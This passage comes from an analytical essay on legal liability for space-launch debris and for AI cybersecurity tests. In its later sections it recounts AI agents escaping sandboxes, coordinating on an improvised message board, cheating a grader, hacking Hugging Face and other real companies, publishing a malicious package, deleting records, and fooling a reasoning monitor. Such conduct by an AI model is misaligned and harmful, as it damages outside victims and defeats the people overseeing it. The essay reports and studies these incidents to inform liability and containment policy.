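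Americans cannot use the treaty against their own government, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. In March 2024, part of a discarded NASA battery pallet smashed through the roof of a family's house in Florida. The family claimed $80,000 from NASA under US negligence law, according to Foot Anstey's *NASA sued for space debris in potentially precedent setting case*. If the same object had hit a Bahamian family's house in Nassau, the Bahamas could have relied on the treaty's absolute liability, provided it had joined.

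But foreign victims cannot start a treaty claim themselves. A government has to present it for them through diplomatic channels within a year. If the two countries have not settled after another year, they may set up a claims commission, as *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* explains. A government may well decide that a damaged car is not worth a diplomatic dispute with an ally.

### Cosmos 954

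Only one accident has produced a formal claim under the treaty. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up as it fell and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris. It claimed about C$6 million, leaving out what it would have spent anyway on things like regular staff. In 1981, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without accepting liability under the treaty.

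It was unclear whether the treaty covered a clean-up. The treaty defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and most of the debris had fallen on empty land. Canada argued that radioactive material had damaged property by making the land unfit for use. The two governments settled without a commission ruling on the question.

*Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* takes Canada's claim as a sign that the treaty may cover indirect losses. The claim seems to be weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Canada got half of what it asked for and about a fifth of what it spent. That was for reactor debris, which is a much stronger case for a clean-up than scraps of metal and insulation on a beach.

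### Mexico's complaint

No foreign government is reported to have made a treaty claim over Starship or received any payment. Britain's one-year deadline for claims over Flight 7 passed in January 2026. Mexico's deadline for the May 2025 debris has probably passed too, but Mexico has until November 2027 to claim for the latest explosion.

Mexico has so far asked for changes to future launches. President Claudia Sheinbaum said on 3 December 2026 that her government had formally requested a joint working group and had suggested moving the launch site elsewhere in the United States (Tribuna, *México pide a Estados Unidos acuerdo sobre espacio aéreo, aclara Sheinbaum*, 2026). In July, she had left open the possibility of legal action (Corona, *Lanzamiento de Space X*, 2026). Profepa is investigating the environmental damage and could find SpaceX liable under Mexican law, separately from any treaty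 claim against the United States.

Either way, Mexico would have to prove that the rocket caused the damage. Absolute liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. Fishermen and a local conservation group blame the launches for lost fish, failed turtle nests and dead dolphins. YAC News reports that Mexico has not released its own study of the debris, finished in July 2025, and that The Washington Post found no established causal link between the launches and the decline in fish. SpaceX says independent tests show that its materials are not toxic, but it has not published the tests.

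SpaceX and the FAA hold the best evidence about the debris. After Flight 7, SpaceX tracked falling pieces partly with videos shot from cruise ships and a Club Med resort, according to *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026). SpaceX gave its report to the FAA, which released a heavily redacted copy. The FAA withheld information about where the pieces fell, which someone who finds a hole in their boat would want.

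### Losses the insurance may not reach

The compulsory insurance policy covers only injury and tangible damage, so it works very well for a damaged car but poorly for many of the other losses.

| Loss | Injury or tangible damage? | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit by debris in Turks and Caicos | Yes | SpaceX's insurer, if the owner claims |
| Alleged damage to homes near the Texas launch site | Yes | SpaceX's insurer, if residents prove the cause |
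| Collecting and storing debris from beaches | Unclear | Residents and local or national governments |
| Extra fuel, crew time and delays | No | Airlines and their passengers |
| Closing an airport during a launch | No | The airport and businesses that rely on it |

The Texas cases are the most conventional. A Starship flight in April 2023 broke windows and damaged cars in the nearby town of Port Isabel, according to Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*. In June 2026, 80 residents sued SpaceX over cracked foundations, burst pipes and warped floors, according to Popa's *80 Texas residents are suing SpaceX* (2026). The FAA sets insurance requirements for each launch, but a crack may have grown over several, so residents might have to show which launch caused the damage to determine which policy should pay.

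Airlines have a weaker claim. A plane that circles for an hour burns fuel and may strand its passengers, but it is not damaged. US courts generally refuse damages for purely financial losses like these, and it is unclear whether the treaty covers them. Each loss may be minor, and Delta said that Flight 7 had "minimal impact" on its operation. But a launch company that never pays for delays has no financial reason to consider them when it decides how often and at what time of day to fly, and only the FAA can make it do so.

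### No injuries so far

The damage from falling debris depends much more on where it lands than on how much there is. A beach patrol handled the 5.9 kg from Playa Bagdad, but 300 grams could destroy an aircraft in flight, according to Aaron Boley, a University of British Columbia professor who studies the danger.

If Flight 7 had brought down the Iberia jet, the loss of 283 people would have come to about $850 million at the FAA's figure of $3 million per casualty, not counting the plane. Insurance would have covered $500 million, leaving at least $350 million for the federal layer. The treaty would also have applied, because it covers aircraft in flight on the same terms as property on the ground, so Spain could have claimed for its citizens without proving fault.

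The FAA calls such an accident "extremely improbable", while the largest pilots' union sees "high potential" for one. The flights so far don't show which is right. Even if each of the three failures in 2025 had carried a one in 20 chance of killing someone, there would still have been about an 86% chance that nobody died. According to an FAA statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Latest Starship Explosion Trashes Poor Caribbean Island*, no Caribbean island faced more than a one in a million chance of a casualty before Flight 7. One explosion without injuries does little to confirm that estimate, because it would also be the expected result if the chance were one in a thousand.

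According to ProPublica, the FAA issued its first safety alert about rocket launches in January 2026, warning pilots that launches could "significantly reduce safety" and that debris can fall in airspace that has not been closed. The risk also grows with the number of launches. If each launch had a one in 10,000 chance of bringing down an airliner, the chance of this happening in a given year would be about 0.25% with 25 launches and about 4.5% with 456.

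## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is not known to have injured anyone or damaged equipment, but Hugging Face had to spend money dealing with OpenAI's test, much as an airline does when its planes circle to avoid falling Starship debris. A legal non-profit and the state of California have since sued OpenAI over the incident. Hugging Face is not known to have sued.

### A test with one company behind it

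OpenAI trained the models, chose the test and hosted it, so this case is simpler than the break-ins that involved an outside evaluator. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a security flaw in software to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first statement about its role, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had followed common practice for such tests by switching off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

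OpenAI ran many copies of these models as agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal system, and then found a way to get online. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and got in using leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws.

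OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board they had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt, and about 700 joined the attack, according to both lawsuits.

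The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check that.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates that would matter in court:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
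| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
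| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for other parts of the company's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. Some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, according to OpenAI.

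Hugging Face does not appear to have published what the incident cost it. Its staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the agents, and the commercial AI tools they tried first refused to process the attack code, so they ran an open model on their own machines (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). Presumably they also had to replace the exposed passwords and check or rebuild the affected servers. Nearly all of these costs are staff time and computing, which matters a great deal for the legal claim.

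### The $100 million request

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to release the complete records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

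The $100 million was not compensation in the legal sense. Delangue did not tie the figure to Hugging Face's losses, and the computing power would have gone to developers and researchers generally. Supplying it might also have cost OpenAI much less than $100 million. As a private settlement, though, it had an advantage, since a court can't order a careless company to fund research that would also protect future victims.

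He got part of what he asked for on the records. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside researchers published 91 pages of their own. Both contain far more detail than a hacked company would normally get, but they are accounts of the records, not the full set. OpenAI also asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the warnings of May and June, which a negligence lawyer would most want to examine.

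There has been no report that OpenAI agreed to provide the computing power, but it did give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets vetted security teams use its models for defence. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, which suggests he valued the relationship more than a court fight. But no judge could enforce his request, as one can when a company sues and demands relevant documents from the other side.

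### A suit by an organisation the agents never touched

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer system without permission.

Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can bring a civil claim under that Act, and LASST does not claim to own anything the agents entered. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful or unfair business practices, including practices that break some other statute. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark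 lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument, because the California Supreme Court accepted an organisation's diverted staff time as a loss in that case. OpenAI might still argue that LASST chose to respond and didn't need to.

LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted in 2025 as AB 316. Under that section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the most obvious defense for the events of July, when agents did things no employee had told them to do.

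Under section 1714.46, a company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had escaped anyway, the section would not make the company liable in negligence, but some proposals for strict AI liability would hold it liable.

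LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing others to do so. Because this part of the order covers only knowing conduct, it might do little to prevent another incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's security leaders did not realise what the agents were doing. LASST also asks the court to ban unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, which could cover how OpenAI sets up and monitors its tests. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

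### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September as part of an investigation into the incident (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC, in the same court as LASST.

Bonta also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, but much of his argument concerns what OpenAI told the public. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents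 during testing in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of who discovered the problem. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring looks worse in Bonta's account, but either way nobody at OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

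Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. He argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The Hugging Face break-in alone would be a weak basis for this claim, since it mainly harmed the company and its customers. The 80 incidents make the claim stronger, particularly if they affected many outsiders. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

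OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical reports, stronger safeguards and continuing talks with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply could hurt OpenAI in court, because if every lab knew that agents might escape, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

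Bonta was still promoting the case in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

### Neither suit would pay Hugging Face

Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit, and the state brought its own suit on behalf of the people of California. The remedies in each case are suited to the plaintiff who brought it.

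| | Delangue's request | LASST's suit | Attorney General's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to OpenAI's conduct | None | Court order against unauthorised access and dangerous practices | Court order to stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance |
| Money or its equivalent | $100m of computing power | No damages | Penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and surrender of profits |
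| Who would benefit financially | Developers building cyber defences | Nobody | Mainly the state, unless a court orders restitution to particular victims |

Restitution is the only item in the table that might get Hugging Face any money, and it probably wouldn't be much. Restitution makes a defendant give back what it took. OpenAI's agents copied code and data, so a court might order OpenAI to delete the copies. But restitution probably wouldn't cover what Hugging Face spent on investigators, because OpenAI never received that money. Hugging Face would face the same problem if it brought its own claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under that law.

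The penalties would go to government, and their size depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. They would owe Delangue's figure of $100 million only if the court found 20,000 violations. That is possible, because California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message to the public as a separate violation. But then the penalties would depend on how widely OpenAI advertised its safety measures and hardly at all on how much damage its agents did.

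The surrender of profits is also hard to apply to a test. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage, so it had no direct sales from that model. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money by skimping on containment, or that the tests helped it build later products, but someone would have to estimate how much those benefits were worth.

A nuisance order can cost a defendant a lot. California courts ordered paint companies to finance a fund for removing lead paint from homes. But such a fund pays to remove a continuing hazard and does not reimburse people for past losses. A similar order against OpenAI might make it pay for better containment or outside monitoring.

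A judgment could still help Hugging Face indirectly. California courts sometimes let a later claimant rely on facts that a defendant disputed and lost on in an earlier case, so a finding that OpenAI knowingly ran unsafe tests could save Hugging Face much of the work of proving its own case. A settlement without such a finding would not help in this way.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove in negligence

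To win damages for negligence, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Hugging Face is based in New York, so the court might first have to decide which state's law applies. The rest of this section assumes that California law applies.

It looks fairly easy to argue that OpenAI took too little care, largely because of its own reports. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to agents using the message board and moving through the internal network, but advised that the run could continue. Stopping it would probably have delayed OpenAI's research by a few days. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before the people leading the response had understood what the message board meant. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond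 sooner.

Anyone who had read the agents' records could also have foreseen harm to Hugging Face, because in May agents in unrelated training runs had already used leaked Hugging Face logins. But OpenAI may have learned this only when it investigated after July, and a court would ask what its staff knew or should have known at the time.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because negligence law does not judge people by hindsight. OpenAI had put the agents in an environment with no direct internet access, and they escaped through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. It had also blocked the known weaknesses in early July before restarting. But TechSpot reported that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment, and proof of that would make Hugging Face's case much easier.

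Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. LASST criticises OpenAI for setting agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Dropping those tasks would have been easy and might have prevented the attack. But solving a task that no earlier model could solve reveals a new ability, so dropping all such tasks would make the test less useful. Limiting how long agents could keep trying seems a better precaution, because OpenAI found that the agents working hardest were the main cause.

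Both companies have called the attack "unprecedented", which helps OpenAI argue that it could not have foreseen it. But a plaintiff normally has to show only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computer systems, had switched off the filters meant to stop them, and had already seen them get onto the internet. An agent breaking into someone's computer seems well within the kind of harm OpenAI could have foreseen.

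Causation should be easy to prove, since OpenAI has traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault because its servers had flaws. California reduces a victim's damages by its share of the fault, so a victim that lost $5 million and was 20% to blame would recover $4 million. The maker of the flawed software inside OpenAI might share the blame, but for financial losses California lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Hugging Face could therefore leave OpenAI to pursue the software maker.

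### The trouble with purely financial loss

US courts usually refuse to award damages for purely financial loss. This rule weakens the airlines' claims over Starship delays, and it could also defeat a claim by Hugging Face, however careless OpenAI was. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage site near Los Angeles had leaked for months, and local businesses lost customers as thousands of residents moved out. The court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, however foreseeable the loss was.

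The court worried about where liability would end. If a shop can sue for lost customers, its suppliers, their employees and the cafés where those employees eat might be able to sue too. California makes exceptions where the defendant and the victim have a special relationship, such as when the defendant was doing work meant to benefit the victim. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such relationship in this test.

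Hugging Face has a better argument than the businesses did. The agents entered its own servers, took its data and forced it to respond, so letting it recover damages would not lead to an endless chain of claimants. It could also argue that an intruder who takes control of a server and changes what runs on it has damaged property, even if the hardware still works. The outcome is hard to predict because courts have disagreed about when lost or altered data counts as property damage, and about whether victims of data breaches can recover their response costs in negligence.

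Suppose Hugging Face spent $3 million investigating and $1 million rebuilding servers, and lost $1 million of business. If a court accepts that the agents damaged the servers, Hugging Face can claim the $1 million for rebuilding and probably much of the other $4 million as a consequence of that damage. If the court finds only financial loss, Hugging Face may recover nothing, even if it proves that OpenAI was careless. An insurer that had covered the $5 million could recover no more than Hugging Face could, because subrogation gives it only Hugging Face's claim.

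This is a poor rule for AI tests because it gives a developer more reason to prevent an agent from breaking a $10,000 machine than from copying a company's private code, even though the copying could cost far more.

### The computer-crime route

Hugging Face could avoid the problem by suing under the Act that LASST cites. The Act lets the owner of a computer system claim compensation for a violation, expressly including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered, damaged or deleted anything. In the invented example, the compensation would cover the $3 million investigation, whether or not the agents had damaged any property. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows civil claims for the cost of responding to a hack.

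But Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is much harder than proving carelessness. LASST has tried to meet this requirement by alleging both that the agents themselves knew they lacked permission and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

OpenAI published a passage of reasoning in which one of its agents called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. If a human employee had written that while hacking a company to finish an assigned task, the employer would probably be liable, because employers are generally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. LASST's slogan, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", draws on that rule. However, an AI agent is not a legal person or an employee, and US courts have not settled whether its reasoning can count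 as its developer's knowledge. Section 1714.46 probably does not settle that question either, because removing a defence does not prove that the defendant knew anything.

The warnings of late May and 27 June suggest that some OpenAI staff knew agents were getting past their limits, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the company knew before 19 July that agents were inside Hugging Face. Failing to grasp an alert is closer to carelessness than to wilful blindness, which usually means deliberately avoiding the truth. The internal messages that could settle what staff knew are not public, but Hugging Face has three years under the Act to sue and ask for them.

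## Anthropic, Irregular and waivers between developers and evaluators

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test alone, so there was little doubt about which company had caused the harm. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July came from tests that also involved Irregular, which had built the test environment. A developer and an evaluator can agree beforehand not to sue each other, as everyone involved in a US space launch must. But such an agreement doesn't compensate the businesses whose systems the models entered, and it may make the two companies less careful.

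### What the models did

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six in which the models reached the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

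- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the invented target. It did this in four separate runs, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
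- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the September assessment, it also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account left out.

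Nobody has published what the victims lost, and nothing suggests that the sums were large. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected anything. Insurance against hacking usually covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so a policy for AI tests would have to accept claims made long after the test.

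### Two accounts of the same mistake

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to run an investigation, but it is not an offer to pay. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the internet connections and reviewed the logs more carefully, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

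Anthropic changed its mind about the models in September and now thinks they were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This shifts some of the blame towards Anthropic, because Irregular had no part in training the models. However, Anthropic still believes nothing would have happened if the environment had been sealed.

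The prompt told the models they had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. In the replayed Opus 4.7 runs, the model went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. So a sentence or two in the prompt might have prevented the incident Anthropic considered most harmful, and would have cost almost nothing to add.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the matching name, which it attributes to "human oversight". Irregular says it normally checks that an invented company does not exist. It adds that the real domain was not widely known, that the models' instructions gave the internal addresses where they should find the target, and that nobody told them to look elsewhere. It also says such tests usually must be finished within 48 to 72 hours, and that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced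 simulations.

Even at that rate, a round of testing could produce an incident, because each round involves thousands of simulations. If the true rate were one in 10,000 and the simulations were independent, a round of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

Outside experts were mostly unimpressed. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping a model off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures". The most useful question came from Greg Casar, a member of Congress, who asked Anthropic's chief executive in a letter (Casar, 2026) whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had collected the network logs of the test environments and who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing them. Before the first run, a developer and an evaluator ought to agree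 in their contract who will collect and review these logs.

The two companies seem to disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and the labs' later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. The count would affect how an insurer and the insured split the losses. If a policy had a $10 million deductible for each event, the insured would pay up to $10 million for one event and up to $40 million for four. The limit on what the insurer pays would multiply in the same way.

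### What a cross-waiver would settle

Neither company is known to have made a claim against the other. If they had signed a broad cross-waiver, neither could.

| Loss | Who suffers it | Effect of a broad cross-waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Searching transcripts, pausing tests, rebuilding safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic cannot recover it from Irregular |
| Investigating, redesigning tests, losing customers | Irregular | Irregular cannot recover it from Anthropic |
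| Checking systems, replacing passwords, restoring records | The businesses the models entered | None |
| Exposure of personal data | Those businesses' users | None |
| Damages paid to outsiders | Whichever company they sue | Depends on the wording |

The waiver would have to be broader than the one in launch law, which covers injury and damage to tangible property. Almost everything in the first two rows of the table is staff time, delay or lost business, so a waiver copied from launch law would still let the two companies sue each other over nearly all of it.

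The last row is the hardest. Suppose a test causes an outsider $50 million in losses, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the evaluator 40%. The outsider sues the developer, which has more money, and collects the full $50 million. The developer could normally recover $20 million from the evaluator. A waiver of each company's *own* losses may not prevent this, because the $20 million was originally the outsider's loss. An evaluator with $10 million in assets could therefore sign a cross-waiver and still be bankrupted by the developer's claim.

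If a waiver also barred such claims, whichever company the outsider sued would bear the whole loss, or as much as it could pay, regardless of who the court found was to blame.

### Why launch law also insures the contractors

This explains why launch law uses waivers but also requires the launch company's insurance policy to protect its contractors. If a similar policy covered the $50 million loss, the insurer would pay the outsider, whichever company the outsider sued, and would have no claim against the evaluator. The regulator also has only one policy to check.

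The shared policy protects the evaluator only up to its limit. If the limit is $100 million and the loss is $200 million, outsiders can still pursue the evaluator for the rest. The federal government doesn't cover losses from AI tests above the insurance, so the evaluator would also need an indemnity from the developer.

In contracts for technology services, the supplier often promises instead to cover certain claims against its customer, perhaps up to the fees it has received. This makes little sense when the customer is a large developer and the supplier is a small evaluator, because a firm with $10 million can pay at most $10 million, even if it has promised more. The liability terms between Anthropic and Irregular do not appear to be public, so it is unclear which company would cover the other. One model bill on AI liability would ban some indemnities because they can move the cost of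 harm away from the company best able to prevent it.

Launch law was designed for launches that normally have one licence holder, but Irregular was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and models from more than one customer attacked the same real domain. The domain's owner would have to work out which developer's model caused which damage to know which policy to claim on, and only the developers and Irregular have the transcripts. A policy attached to the evaluator's test environment, with each developer paying part of the premium, would avoid this. The insurer would presumably charge for the risk that a single mistake could affect every customer at once.

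### The $200,000 check

Suppose an evaluator can spend $200,000 on checking that its test environment is sealed. The check cuts the chance of a $200 million loss to outsiders from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected loss by $1 million, so the check is worth making. But if a waiver and an indemnity protect the evaluator from the entire loss, the check saves the evaluator nothing.

The developer now bears the whole loss, so it would gain $1 million from the check and should be willing to add $200,000 to the evaluator's fee. This works if the developer knows which check to ask for and can confirm that the evaluator made it. In the Irregular tests, neither company knew that the internet connection was open. Anthropic would probably have been willing to pay for a check of the connection, but it did not think it needed one.

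A waiver can make an evaluator less careful, but how much depends on what the evaluator had to lose. An evaluator with only $10 million is judgment-proof. Even without a waiver, the check saves it just $50,000 in expected payments, which is far too little to make it run the check. For an evaluator that can pay $200 million, a waiver removes the full $1 million incentive to be careful.

| Arrangement | What the check saves an evaluator with $10m | What it saves one with $200m |
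|---|---|---|
| No protection | $50,000 | $1m |
| Full protection | Nothing | Nothing |
| Protection above a $1m deductible | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| No protection if a court finds gross negligence | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| No protection if the evaluator skipped this check | $100,000 | $2m |
| No fee until the evaluator proves it made the check | The fee | The fee |

*The check costs $200,000. The example assumes that an unprotected evaluator owes the whole loss, and that a court would find gross negligence in one case out of four if the evaluator skipped the check and never if it made it.*

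**Deductibles** would give the evaluator little incentive to reduce the risk here. It would need to bear $40 million of the loss before a half-percentage-point cut in the risk was worth $200,000 to it. Few small evaluators could pay that, and any that could would need less protection. A modest deductible might still discourage small, frequent accidents, which resemble what happened in the Irregular tests much more than a $200 million disaster does.

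**An exception for gross negligence**, meaning carelessness far beyond an ordinary slip, would be stricter than launch law, where the waivers exclude only wilful misconduct. But nobody would know in advance whether a court would find gross negligence. Mittelsteadt's remark suggests that leaving the internet connected was a very basic failure. Irregular could answer that neither company noticed and that it had a process for checking names. The two sides could argue about this for years, and each would have a reason to say as little as possible in the meantime.

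A better contract would name the required checks and withdraw protection from an evaluator that skips one. This doubles the incentive compared with ordinary strict liability, because an evaluator that makes the check no longer faces any liability. Shavell's argument about negligence works in the same way. But the $10 million evaluator would still save only half of what the check costs. The threat of a bill after an accident can't make a small firm carry out the check, so somebody has to insist on it before the test starts.

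### Conditions an insurer could set

Anthropic has already written something close to a list of insurance conditions. After the break-ins it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and it resumed them on new terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to:

- run the tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
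- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision;
- confirm that the task can be solved, because agents look for other routes when it can't;
- tell the model what it may and may not touch, in the form of instructions;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside the agreed scope.

An insurer can easily verify the seal, but would find it harder to verify the quality of the monitoring. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An insurer that gave a discount to any evaluator with monitoring would therefore give it to some whose monitors do not work.

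Conditions also put outsiders at risk, because if the insurer can refuse to pay when the evaluator skips a check, victims lose their cover through the same carelessness that hurt them. Launch law partly addresses this by keeping the policy in force for the other insured companies, but an outsider who can prove only that the evaluator was careless may have no claim against the developer. It would be safer to make the insurer pay the victim in every case and then let it recover a fixed sum from the company that broke the condition, as a small exception to the rule that the insurer cannot sue contractors.

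An evaluator's reputation also gives it a reason to be careful, one that no waiver can remove. If an accident would cost an evaluator $40 million in future profits, it would make the $200,000 check without any legal threat. Irregular's customers are among the largest AI companies, and there are few of them, so losing even one could hurt. But reputation encourages care only if people find out about accidents. If half of all accidents stayed secret, the loss from one that became public would have to be $80 million to create the same incentive. Anthropic found its four cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

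### Keeping small evaluators in business

The main argument for protecting evaluators is that small ones could not survive a claim. METR (2026), a non-profit, said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations, but even an evaluator that wins a lawsuit can be in trouble, because defending one is expensive. Few evaluators can negotiate good terms on their own. METR had a law firm for its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as Neal & Leroy (2026) announced. Unpaid researchers who test models independently usually have no contract in which a developer could promise to protect them.

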